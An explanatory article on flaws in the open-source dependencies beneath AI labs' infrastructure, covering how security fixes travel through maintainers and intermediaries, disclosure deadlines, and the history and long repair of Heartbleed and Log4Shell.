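# Flaws in open-source dependencies that AI labs cannot fix on their own schedule

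## How a security fix reaches an AI lab

Open-source software has public source code and a licence that lets anyone run, change and share it. Nearly every modern program contains a lot of it. A programmer who needs to open an encrypted connection or unpack a compressed file usually installs a component that somebody else wrote, which becomes a dependency of their program. That component usually has dependencies of its own, which are called transitive dependencies of the program. The installer fetches these automatically, so many people run code from projects they have never heard of.

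Each project has one or more maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and publish new versions. Some are paid and many are volunteers. They publish each new version as a release, usually by uploading it to a registry, a public collection of packages that anyone can download. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Programmers describe a project as upstream of its users, and the users as downstream.

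A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break a program's security. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities gives each one a CVE number, such as CVE-2021-44228. Anyone can search open-source code for vulnerabilities, and an AI lab has better tools for this than most, but only a maintainer can add a fix to the version that everybody uses.

### The open-source layers under a lab

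Much of a typical AI stack is open source. The servers run Linux, OpenSSL encrypts their connections, and nginx directs incoming web traffic. Programs run inside containers, which are sealed bundles of a program and the files it needs. A small tool named runc starts the containers, and Kubernetes distributes them across many machines. The stack also includes databases such as PostgreSQL, many Python and JavaScript packages, the PyTorch framework for training models, and inference frameworks such as vLLM, which run trained models and return their answers.

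These layers have flaws. By November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard of vulnerabilities its Claude models find in open-source code listed CVE entries for the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, nginx, PostgreSQL and runc. The runc flaw allowed a container image to write to the host machine's files, which containers are meant to prevent.

The labs acknowledge how much they depend on open-source software. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), the non-profit home of Linux, Kubernetes and PyTorch, announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, spoke of "the open source foundations we all depend on". Anthropic's, Vitaly Gudanets, said that open source underpins nearly every software system in the world. Google made the same point about the internet in *Our latest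 investment in open source security for the AI era*. These are general statements written for publicity, and none lists the open-source software that a lab uses.

Two months later, Anthropic was more specific in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on hunting for flaws with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that the 1,000 or so open-source projects it had scanned underpin "much of our own infrastructure", and it promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. The promise is useful but narrow. It covers only newly adopted packages and does not mention their transitive dependencies, and scanning does not fix the flaws it finds.

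Labs tend to have the least visibility into their transitive dependencies. *The Anthropic SDK Looks Safe. Two of Its Transitive Dependencies Aren't*, a blog post from the small toolmaker getcommit.dev, traces the dependencies of the JavaScript package that customers install to call Claude. That package has 14 maintainers and about 15 million downloads a week. It depends on json-schema-to-ts, which in turn depends on ts-algebra. Each of those two has only one maintainer, and ts-algebra had gone more than a year without a release. Despite the post's title, neither fact is a vulnerability, since a small library can go without releases because it is finished. But if somebody found a flaw in ts-algebra, the official fix would depend on its one maintainer.

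### The path of one fix

A fix starts with a suspected flaw. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. Someone then has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and find out whether a fix already exists. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do much of this checking.

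The finder next writes to the maintainers privately, because a public report would also inform attackers. The maintainers acknowledge the report, which means only that they have answered it. They then find the cause, change the code, test the change and publish a release. Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" at this point, but warns that many users may still not have the patch.

A fix often passes through intermediaries between its release and the lab. Linux distributions such as Debian package thousands of projects and often backport a fix, which means applying it to the older version their users run. Publishers of container images have to rebuild them with the fix. If another library includes its own copy of the flawed component, that library's maintainers must update the copy and publish a new release. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, named this delay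 the "upstream patch gap", the period when a fix exists but the people who ship the product have not yet added it. Willis had mostly chips and their drivers in mind, but any long chain of suppliers produces the same gap. Willis considers a flaw fixed only when the user has downloaded and installed the update.

Finally, the lab's engineers have to notice the release, test it, rebuild any software that contains the flawed version, and restart that software, because a running program keeps the old code in memory.

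The exposure window is the time during which an attacker could use the flaw against a given user. Strictly, it opens on the day the lab first installs the flawed version, perhaps years before anyone notices. Nobody can shorten that stretch afterwards, so the useful sum starts at discovery:

exposure after discovery = reporting + acknowledgement + code change + release + repackaging + installation

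In a hypothetical case, a lab's engineers choose a web framework to serve its model. The framework depends on a small parser, two levels down the dependency tree, that the engineers did not choose and that has a serious flaw. The framework works with only one exact version of the parser, so a new parser release does not help the lab until the framework's maintainers publish their own release.

| Step | Who acts | Days (invented) |
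|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw and report it | Finder | 5 |
| Acknowledge the report | Parser's maintainer | 10 |
| Write and test the fix | Parser's maintainer | 18 |
| Publish the parser release | Parser's maintainer | 3 |
| Take in the new parser and release the framework | Framework's maintainers | 14 |
| Rebuild the container image | Image publisher | 7 |
| Test and install | The lab | 6 |
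| Total | | 63 |

The lab controls six of the 63 days. Even if its engineers installed the new image in one day, the window would still be 58 days long. A lab that had found the flaw itself would also control the five days of confirming and reporting, and it could send a patch with the report, which might shorten the 18-day wait. Other people control the remaining waits. The parser's release comes out on day 36. From then on, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out where the flaw was, but the lab won't have the fix installed for another 27 days.

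According to Anthropic, companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, a faster pace than open-source maintainers had managed with the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers working through a disclosure process. The direction of the difference is consistent with the sum above, but the comparison cannot show how large the effect of ownership is, because it involves different flaws found by different models.

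Labs also try to shorten their own part of the delay. Ziyad Edher, an engineer at Anthropic, told the security vendor Socket that staff had been reviewing five to ten dependencies a day by hand, at 15 minutes each, and that updates added to the work. Anthropic then built Socket's scores into its approval process, so packages that meet set thresholds are now approved automatically and a person reviews the rest. Socket says this cut manual review by 95%, but the claim comes from its own advertising. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, also describes regular vulnerability scans of the company's dependencies and containers in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Such scans help a lab notice sooner that it is running a flawed version, but they don't affect how soon the parser's maintainer reads their email.

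A lab can also make a flaw harder to exploit while it waits for a patch. In its May update, Anthropic recommended hardened default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, saying that these help even if the patch is late.

### What "unfixable" means here

The lab is free under the licence to repair its own copy of the parser on the first day, without asking anyone. It can run a private patch or even a fork, which is a separately maintained copy of the whole project. Calling the flaw "unfixable" therefore only makes sense as a claim about schedule, upkeep and trust.

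The lab cannot control when the maintainers release an official fix. If it patches the flaw privately, its engineers must reapply the patch to every new release until the maintainers adopt an equivalent one. They must also be confident that changing code they did not write closes the hole without breaking something else. This is manageable for one parser but much harder for thousands of components. If the lab leaves the fix to the maintainers, it must largely trust each release.

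"Unfixable" also covers situations that call for different responses. In one, there is no official fix. The maintainers may not have replied, may still be working on it, or may have decided that the flaw is outside what their project is meant to prevent. The lab can patch its own copy, switch off the affected feature or wait. The flaw in the official version can fairly be called unfixable on the lab's schedule.

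In other cases, a fix exists but the lab has not installed it. The fix for Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in a volunteer-run Java logging library, was famously available long before everyone had installed it. Who is responsible for the delay depends on where the fix is held up. The lab is waiting on others if the framework's maintainers have not adopted the new parser, but the delay is its own if the rebuilt image has been in the registry for a month.

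The third possibility is that the release itself is malicious. In the xz Utils case, discovered in 2024, an attacker became a trusted maintainer of a widely used compression tool and put a back door into its official releases. Analysts at Google Cloud judge that tampering with source code or update channels remains rare in traditional software supply chains. They cite a handful of cases in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage aimed at few victims. They contrast this with the open-source ecosystem, where they track malicious packages separately. Clinton lists poisoned dependencies among the threats that Anthropic designs against, with the added worry that an AI coding agent may take one in as trusted input.

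Malicious releases rule out simple advice about when to update. A lab that installs every release within an hour keeps its downstream lag close to zero, but it will also be among the first to run any back door. Waiting a week gives other people time to spot the back door, but it also leaves every ordinary flaw unfixed for a week longer.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw must decide how long to keep it secret. Publishing at once alerts attackers before users have a fix, but never publishing gives a slow vendor little reason to hurry and leaves users unknowingly running flawed code. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, keeps it under embargo while they work, and publishes after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first.

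The customary deadline for fixing a reported flaw is 90 days. Since 2021, Project Zero has followed a policy it calls "90+30", which gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and, if they meet that deadline, gives users another 30 to install it before the details are published. In July 2025 Willis announced a trial addition to the policy. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor or project, the product and the deadline, without technical details, to give downstream users advance notice. Project Zero was still giving 90 days in November 2026, when its public list showed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

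Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published that November, replaces the 90-day window with a limit of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. The new limits apply to reports made from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep their old deadlines. The 90-day window assumed that fixes move at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug in the meantime. Anthropic argues that AI has undermined both assumptions, since models can help write fixes and a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. It reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common but gives no figure.

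Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets maintainers who are making progress ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days, with a possible seven more. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days (previously 30), Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally withholds the full technical details for 30 days (previously 45) so that downstream users have time to install the patch. It also commits to attaching a candidate patch where it can, and to agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

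The maintainer of the invented parser took 31 days from report to release, which would have left 59 days to spare under the old rule. Under the new one, the flaw becomes public a day before the fix, unless the maintainer has asked for the extension and Anthropic has granted it. The lab finishes installing the fix 27 days after the parser's release, three days before the full details appear. The old policy would have left it 18 days. Anthropic concedes that shorter timelines may put more pressure on maintainers, and while a deadline can lead a volunteer to prioritize a report, it does not give them more time to work on it.

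Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. In the same announcement, it admitted that some high- and critical-severity flaws reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings, identified 168 that were due to reach the 90-day mark within a month, and called that period "the real test". The policy describes what Anthropic "aims" to do, and in practice Anthropic has tended to give maintainers more time.

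OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, set no strict timeline from the start. The company usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it reserves the right to go public if, for instance, attackers are exploiting the flaw or the maintainer cannot be reached or fails to act. Because each lab sets its own rules, maintainers have to keep track of several timelines. In June 2026, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared response team for critical open-source projects with a single disclosure process.

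When OpenAI's researchers find a flaw in someone else's code, its policy calls for a member of the disclosure team to check whether OpenAI uses that code and, if so, to bring in the teams concerned. So a lab that finds a flaw in a shared component can start protecting itself during the embargo, while a rival running the same component may hear nothing until the release or the deadline.

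## 2014 to 2021: volunteer-run code and the Log4Shell flaw

Before 2014, many programmers believed that open-source code was safer than closed code because anyone could read it. The best-known statement of this belief comes from Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He also printed Torvalds's correction that the person who finds a bug is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part. Raymond expected bugs to be both found and understood quickly.

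The belief was reasonable up to a point. *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, notes that ten programmers at one company are unlikely to review their code as well as the whole world could. But people don't necessarily read code just because they're allowed to, and in 2014 it became clear how few had been looking at one very important library.

### Heartbleed and the people behind OpenSSL

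Heartbleed was a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which lets one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection still works. The code did not check whether the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever the server held next to them in memory, which could include passwords. About 18% of encrypted websites were affected, according to Coding Horror. The mistake had been in public code for more than two years. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* observes that this was not supposed to happen to code that people worked with daily.

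Very few people worked on OpenSSL. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled its money, told KALW (2014), a San Francisco radio station, that only one person worked solely on the software. He described the developers to LinuxInsider as "mostly part-time volunteers with full-time day jobs". Donations came to about $2,000 a year. ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, calculated that this would pay for roughly 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to work on more than half a million lines of code.

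The project had more money than that sum suggests. According to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), the foundation also earned money from support contracts and consulting, though its revenue had never passed $1 million. But paid work for clients competed with unpaid maintenance. In a post that Zeus News linked to, Marquess wrote that one of the main developers could bring in far more commercial revenue if he were willing to neglect OpenSSL.

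Heartbleed took two years to find, but the developers fixed it soon after they learned of it. ADTmag called the repair surprisingly fast for such a small community. The episode therefore fits Torvalds's correction rather well.

The public sent $9,000 in the first days after Heartbleed became public, but Marquess considered this nowhere near enough to sustain the project, according to Kerner's *More $ Less Heartbleed?*. Later that April, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Facebook, Google and others pledged millions to open source, according to *Tech giants, chastened by Heartbleed, finally agree to fund OpenSSL* (2014), a news report that a user named jeremy reposted on a Linux forum. The companies were paying for a library that had just failed publicly, and ACM Queue commented that IT security is "a game you can win only by losing first". Nine months before that failure, the volunteers behind a Java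 library called Log4j had accepted a new feature containing a worse flaw, which would remain in the code until 2021.

### How long fixes took to spread

Researchers spent much of this period measuring patch lag, the delay between the report of a flaw and its repair. *Empirical Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Python Packages* (Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, 2023) compares the dates of 1,396 vulnerability reports with the release dates of the 698 PyPI packages they affected. The reports came from the database of the security company Snyk and ran up to June 2021. Half of the flaws went undiscovered for more than three years. After discovery, the median wait for a fixed release was two months. About 7% took more than a year, and most of the packages involved had few users and no active maintainer.

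The same researchers then looked at 2,224 Python projects on GitHub. More than half had published at least one release with a vulnerable dependency, and the median project took seven months to move to a safe version. This figure isn't directly comparable with the maintainers' delay, which was less than a third as long. The seven months start when a project publishes a release with the vulnerable version in it, which may be before any fix existed, so they may include part of the maintainers' delay. The study counted only direct dependencies.

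In *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes*, Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) traced the fixes for 617 npm vulnerabilities through more than 416,000 downstream packages, including those that depended on the vulnerable package only indirectly. When the fix was in the newest line of a package's releases, packages that used that package directly took a median of 164 days to adopt the fix. The median was 157 days for packages at the second level of dependency, 130 for those at the third, and 112 for those further away.

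These delays come one after another, so adding the first three medians gives 451 days for a fix to pass through three levels. That total is rough, since medians do not strictly add up, and it may be too low, because the researchers measured only packages that eventually adopted the fix. Direct users adopted fixes for high-severity flaws in a median of 91 days, compared with 194 for medium-severity ones.

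Some of the delay comes from how maintainers publish fixes. Chinthanet and colleagues examined 231 releases that contained fixes by hand and found that the median fix was ten lines long, while the median release changed 219 lines. A user who wants only the fix has to accept the other changes too, and ideally test them. Maintainers may also hold a finished fix until their next planned release. The maintainers of the networking library socket.io merged one fix in April 2012 and released it 89 days later, and anyone reading the public code during that time could have seen the change.

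*Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation* (2023), a later npm study, found that most affected packages released a fix within a day of the flaw's publication, and that their dependents stayed vulnerable mainly because they were slow to adopt it. The one-day figure leaves out the private stage of disclosure before publication. Measured from discovery, the median time to a fix on npm was 11 days, according to Alfadel and colleagues' comparison with earlier work.

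All these medians leave out flaws that nobody fixed. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) found no known fix for 42% of 2,786 vulnerabilities in the JavaScript and Ruby registries. The true share of flaws left unfixed is probably lower, because the data included more than 400 malicious packages, which a registry would normally delete rather than repair.

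### Why a logging library ran strangers' code

Log4j records what a Java program does so that engineers can later work out what went wrong. Much of what programs record comes from strangers. For example, if someone fails to log in, the program may record the username they typed.

Log4j sometimes changed this text as it wrote the record. A feature called lookups replaced placeholders in the text with values, such as a setting from the program's environment, so programmers did not have to fetch those values themselves.

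In July 2013, a user asked the Log4j team to add a lookup based on JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, and supplied the code. JNDI, a standard part of Java, lets a program fetch data or software objects by name, sometimes from another computer. The team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report of a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents.

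An attacker could exploit this by sending a program text that contained a JNDI placeholder and the address of a server the attacker controlled. When the program logged the text, Log4j treated the placeholder as an instruction and contacted the server. The server's response led the program to load and run the attacker's code. The attacker needed no password, and nobody had to click on anything. The flaw became known as Log4Shell, and government analysts gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

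Heartbleed came from a mistake, as OpenSSL's developers had left out a length check they would have wanted. In Log4Shell, Log4j expanded placeholders and JNDI fetched objects from other machines, both as designed. This was dangerous because strangers could write the placeholders. Many versions had the risky setting on by default.

This made the flaw hard to find by ordinary means. The developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed it, though an extensive audit might have found it. The Board believed that a focused review by someone who understood JNDI's risks could have caught it in 2013, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. In 2016, two researchers publicly demonstrated at the Black Hat security conference how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code. Although Log4j was widely used, with 28.6 million downloads in three months of 2021,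 more than eight years passed before anyone reported the flaw to its maintainers.

### From a private report to a fourth release

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Log4j. Chen described the flaw, pointed to the code responsible and included a working demonstration.

The foundation decided an embargo would be impractical because so many people used Log4j. It also has no customer list, so it could not have warned users privately. The developers therefore worked on the fix in public, and the first proposed change appeared on 29 November. They added the fix to the main code on 5 December and published a release candidate, a version for final testing, the next day, but did not yet issue a security warning.

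The earliest known use of the flaw began on 1 December and lasted two days. The company that observed it thought somebody was testing Chen's demonstration. The Board reviewed classified and public evidence and found no other confirmed use before 9 December.

That day, Chen wrote again that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. A security company called BoundaryX had posted a partly obscured screenshot of an attack. Its post analysed the release candidate, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX had discovered the flaw by reading the fix, but could not confirm this. If so, the public fix revealed the flaw before users had a finished release to install.

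The developers brought the release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, 16 days after Chen's first email. This was much faster than the two-month median for Python packages, but still a day too late. Many researchers were now reading Log4j's code, and they soon found more flaws, which were fixed in three later releases. The dates below for those releases are the ones the Board gives for the flaws they fixed.

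| Release | Date in December 2021 | What it fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 | The original flaw, in most configurations | Attackers could still run code in some less common configurations |
| 2.16.0 | 14 | The gap left by 2.15.0 | Attackers could crash some programs with a lookup that referred to itself endlessly |
| 2.17.0 | 18 | The endless lookup | Someone able to edit Log4j's configuration could make it run code |
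| 2.17.1 | 28 | The configuration flaw | None of these four flaws |

Users also had to work out how urgent each update was, and early information could mislead them. Apache first described the gap in 2.15.0 as a way to crash a program. It later rated the gap critical, with a score of 9.0, because it could let attackers run code. An engineer who had read only the early notice could reasonably have decided that 2.16.0 could wait until after the holidays.

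The last flaw was far less serious, because an attacker who can edit a program's logging configuration already has a good deal of control over the program. Under the rules now on Apache's *Security* page, the Log4j team would not count such a problem as a vulnerability.

The volunteers who maintained Log4j had to produce four releases in 18 days and backport fixes for people who still ran Java 6 or Java 7. The Board noted that projects like theirs generally have no dedicated team to investigate reports and no security staff to check changes as they are made. The foundation did have clear procedures for testing and approving code, and it quickly recognised how serious the flaw was. The Board did not find that the volunteers had been careless.

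Apache had ended support for Log4j 1, the older generation of the library, in 2015, and would not fix a flaw related to Log4Shell that researchers reported in it in December 2021. People who still used Log4j 1 could check that their configuration avoided the dangerous feature, or move to Log4j 2.

One company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable machines within two hours of the flaw's publication. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts per second to exploit it, although some came from researchers and were hard to tell apart from attacks. Criminals used the flaw to install ransomware and cryptocurrency miners, and the security firm Check Point observed state-backed hackers using it too. By July 2022, however, the Board had concluded that attackers had generally exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack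 on critical infrastructure. The Board was somewhat cautious about these findings because many organisations do not record such attacks and few have to report them.

### Why users could not simply update

Many organisations did not know where they were running Log4j. Programmers had built it into thousands of other components, often several layers below the software a user had chosen. One US government department spent 33,000 hours responding to the flaw on its own networks.

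Google (2021) measured the spread with Open Source Insights, its tool for mapping dependencies. It examined every version of every package in Maven Central, the main public registry for Java. On 16 December it counted 35,863 packages with at least one version that depended on the affected code, more than 8% of the registry. The average vulnerability in Maven Central affected 2% of packages.

Google later halved its count of affected packages. The CVE entry had originally named two parts of Log4j, but a correction made clear that only log4j-core had the flaw. Counting only log4j-core, Google found just over 17,000 affected packages, about 4% of the registry, as of 19 December. A quarter of them already had a fixed version. The larger figure still circulates, partly because news outlets reported it before the correction, as The Record did in *Google: More than 35,000 Java packages impacted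 by Log4j vulnerabilities*.

Only about 7,000 of the original 35,863 packages used Log4j directly. For more than 80%, it was more than one level down the dependency tree. Google wrote that it was five levels down for a majority, and as many as nine for some. Google did not recalculate these depths after its correction, so the exact shares may be off. Depth matters because Java packages commonly specify one particular version of each dependency, as the web framework in the earlier example did, so a fix usually requires a new release at every level above the flawed package.

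Suppose that an AI lab has written a Java application that uses a web toolkit. The toolkit uses a search client, the search client uses a configuration reader, and the configuration reader uses Log4j. Each team needs one week to test a new version of the component below it and publish its own release. These are the dates on which each version of Log4j would arrive:

| Log4j version | Log4j | Configuration reader | Search client | Web toolkit | Lab's application |
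|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10 Dec | 17 Dec | 24 Dec | 31 Dec | 7 Jan |
| 2.16.0 | 14 Dec | 21 Dec | 28 Dec | 4 Jan | 11 Jan |
| 2.17.0 | 18 Dec | 25 Dec | 1 Jan | 8 Jan | 15 Jan |
| 2.17.1 | 28 Dec | 4 Jan | 11 Jan | 18 Jan | 25 Jan |

The search client's team cannot pass on the first fix before 17 December, because the configuration reader has no fixed version until then. By the time 2.15.0 reaches the lab, it has been publicly known for more than three weeks that the fix is incomplete. The four teams above Log4j have to publish 16 releases between them over the holidays. Waiting for 2.17.1 would spare them 12 of those releases but leave the lab without any fix until 25 January. If the search client has no active maintainer, the official fix gets no further than the configuration reader.

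The lab can replace the flawed version of Log4j without waiting for other maintainers to update their libraries. When a Java dependency tree lists several versions of the same package, the build tool normally uses the one nearest the top. The lab's engineers can therefore add Log4j 2.17.1 to their application's own list of dependencies, and the build tool will use it instead of the version the configuration reader specifies. To do this, they have to know that Log4j is there and accept the risk that the three libraries in between won't work properly with a version their maintainers never tested.

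It also only works for software the lab builds itself. If Log4j is inside a product the lab bought, the lab has to wait for the vendor. The Board found that many security teams in this position used stopgaps. Some deleted the file containing the JNDI lookup from their copy of Log4j, and others blocked vulnerable servers from making outgoing connections or took them off the network.

JavaScript developers more often ask for a range of versions, so that the next build automatically picks up the newest release in that range. A fix can then reach projects higher in the dependency tree without a new release at every level. Google acknowledged that new problems arrive just as easily as fixes this way.

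Google's researchers were impressed by the early response. Less than a week after the disclosure, maintainers had fixed 4,620 packages, or 13% of the original count. But the researchers also found that only 48% of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws in Java packages had ever been fixed, and they expected the rest of the Log4j repair to take years.

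## 2022 to 2025: how much of Log4Shell was repaired

Nobody has a list of every copy of Log4j in use, so nobody knows what share of them still contains Log4Shell. Security companies have instead counted what they can see, mostly downloads from Maven Central and their own customers' machines and applications. Their figures for late 2022 and 2023 alone range from 2.5% to 72%, mostly because each company chose to count different things.

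### The forecast of July 2022

Seven months after the disclosure, the Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". It based this forecast on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, gathered in 90 days. It had no count of machines to project from. The Board acknowledged that it had not reached every sector, and that medical devices and home networking equipment might have fared differently. Such devices often go years without an update, so if the omission skewed the forecast, it probably made it too optimistic.

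The Board blamed slow repairs on the difficulty of finding Log4j, a lack of resources, and vendors that had not updated their products. Even when an update was available, installing it could disrupt a working system. The repair effort also delayed other work, including fixes for other vulnerabilities.

### Machines and organisations in 2022

The most quoted figure comes from Tenable (2022), which sells vulnerability scanners. It reported, based on more than 500 million tests, that 72% of organisations were still vulnerable on 1 October 2022. In the same data, only 2.5% of assets were vulnerable, down from 10% in December 2021. An asset is any one item Tenable can examine, such as a laptop, server, phone or container.

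Both figures can be right, because one vulnerable machine is enough to make an organisation vulnerable. If every asset had an independent 2.5% chance of containing the flaw, the chance that an organisation with n assets had at least one vulnerable asset would be:

1 − 0.975ⁿ

The formula gives 72% at only 50 assets and 92% at 100. In practice, a company that has missed one server has often missed others like it, so vulnerable copies cluster and more organisations are clean than the formula predicts. But the 72% mostly reflects how hard it is for an organisation to remove every vulnerable copy. The share of machines that were vulnerable had fallen by three-quarters in ten months.

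Tenable also reported that 53% of organisations were vulnerable "during the time period of the study", but did not explain how this is consistent with its figure of 72% at the end of the study.

Of the assets that were vulnerable in October 2022, 29% had been fully repaired before the flaw returned. These made up 0.7% of all the assets, so the 29% is not the share of repairs that failed. Tenable's security chief, Bob Huber, blamed new equipment that arrives with the old flaw. The flaw can also return if an engineer repairs a running container but not the image it started from, because the next restart loads the unrepaired software.

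Official deadlines had mixed results at best. On 17 December 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with Log4j within two weeks. Ten months later, Tenable found that 30% of government organisations had fully repaired it, barely above the 28% for all organisations. This is weak evidence against deadlines, because Tenable's category probably includes many bodies that the order did not cover, and CISA also accepted stopgaps.

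### Applications in 2023

Veracode's *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities* is based on scans of 38,278 applications at 3,866 organisations between August and November 2023. All of these applications used some version of Log4j, and 2.8% of them, or roughly 1,070, used a version with Log4Shell.

Veracode's larger headline figure, 38%, counted applications with any vulnerable version of Log4j. Most of these used the unsupported Log4j 1.2, which does not contain Log4Shell but has other serious flaws. Another 3.8% of applications used version 2.17.0, which fixed all but the flaw that requires an attacker to edit the logging configuration. Veracode suggested that these teams had rushed to patch during the emergency and then stopped updating again. Some may have reasonably decided that this last flaw did not justify another release.

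IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* misreports Veracode's figures. It says nearly 3,900 organisations were still using vulnerable versions of Log4j across more than 38,000 applications, but those are the totals for Veracode's whole sample, including the 62% of applications with no known vulnerable version.

Veracode's 2.8% is close to Tenable's 2.5% only by coincidence. Tenable's total includes phones and laptops that may never have had Log4j, while Veracode looked only at applications that use it. Veracode's customers also pay to have their code scanned, so they are probably more careful than most organisations. Neither company had data on organisations that do no scanning.

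### Downloads from 2021 to 2026

Sonatype, which runs Maven Central and sells tools for managing dependencies, has the longest series of measurements of which Log4j versions are being downloaded. Its *Critical Log4j Vulnerability Still Being Downloaded 40% of the Time* (2022) is dated December 2022, but it reports fewer than five million downloads since 10 December, which only fits December 2021. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* summarises Sonatype's data for early 2022, and Cloud Wars gave an update in October 2022 or later. The 2025 count is from Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*. Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026) gives two figures for 2026.

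| Period | Log4j downloads | Vulnerable share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to about 22 December 2021 | Nearly 5 million | 40% | Sonatype |
| 4 February to 10 March 2022 | Not given | 41% | HEAL Security |
| December 2021 to at least October 2022 | Over 130 million | 34% | Cloud Wars |
| The last 24 hours of that period | Not given | 25% | Cloud Wars |
| 2025 | Nearly 300 million | About 13% | Sonatype |
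| 2026 as a whole | Not given | Nearly 12% | Woollacott |
| Latest count in 2026, apparently one month | 24.3 million | 10.3% | Woollacott |

The 34% is a running average that includes the bad first weeks, so the 25% better reflects the situation when Cloud Wars wrote. The definition of "vulnerable" also varies slightly. The 41% covers only versions before 2.15.0, so it excludes 2.15.0 itself, an incomplete fix that Veracode counted as vulnerable.

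The number of vulnerable downloads has fallen much less than their share of the total, because total downloads grew so much. Thirty-four per cent of 130 million is about 44 million, spread over at least ten months, or at most about 4.5 million a month. In 2025 the rate was about 3.3 million a month. The monthly number therefore fell by roughly a quarter at most, while the share fell by more than half.

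This figure counts downloads, which Sonatype itself warns are "events, not installs or unique apps", so it could overstate or understate the number of unrepaired systems. A company whose build server keeps no local copies and runs 500 builds a day could download the same vulnerable version of Log4j 15,000 times a month for a single program. Another company that downloaded Log4j once in 2020 and has run it on 1,000 servers ever since would add nothing to the count.

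Most downloads from Maven Central are automated. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the three largest cloud providers account for 86% of all downloads, and that much of the repeat traffic comes from a small number of build systems. Some downloads of vulnerable versions are harmless or deliberate. HEAL Security mentions testing by both researchers and attackers. Maven Central still offers the old versions, and IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* quotes the defence that some users have a legitimate need, or even a legal duty, to build older software.

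The main figure for production systems in 2025 comes from a survey by Azul (2025), which sells a version of Java. It reported that 49% of companies still had vulnerabilities from Log4j in production. The figure is a share of companies, like Tenable's 72%, and is self-reported. It is unclear how many companies meant Log4Shell and how many meant the flaws in Log4j 1.

Tenable, Veracode and Sonatype all profit when customers worry about old vulnerabilities. Tenable and Veracode led with their more alarming numbers, though they also published the smaller ones. On balance, the evidence suggests a large and fairly quick repair in 2022, followed by a slow decline in the remaining vulnerable software that had not ended by December 2026. That is consistent with the Board's forecast, which covers at least another five years.

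### Attacks on the copies that remain

Attackers were still trying to exploit Log4Shell in 2025. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) recorded attack traffic reaching 209 internet addresses in India from December 2021 to October 2025. No real services run at these addresses, so anything that arrives is unsolicited. The study collected 704,407 complete messages and classed 93% of them as full attempts to run code or install malware rather than probes. Traffic peaked in 2023, and the next-highest peak was in 2025.

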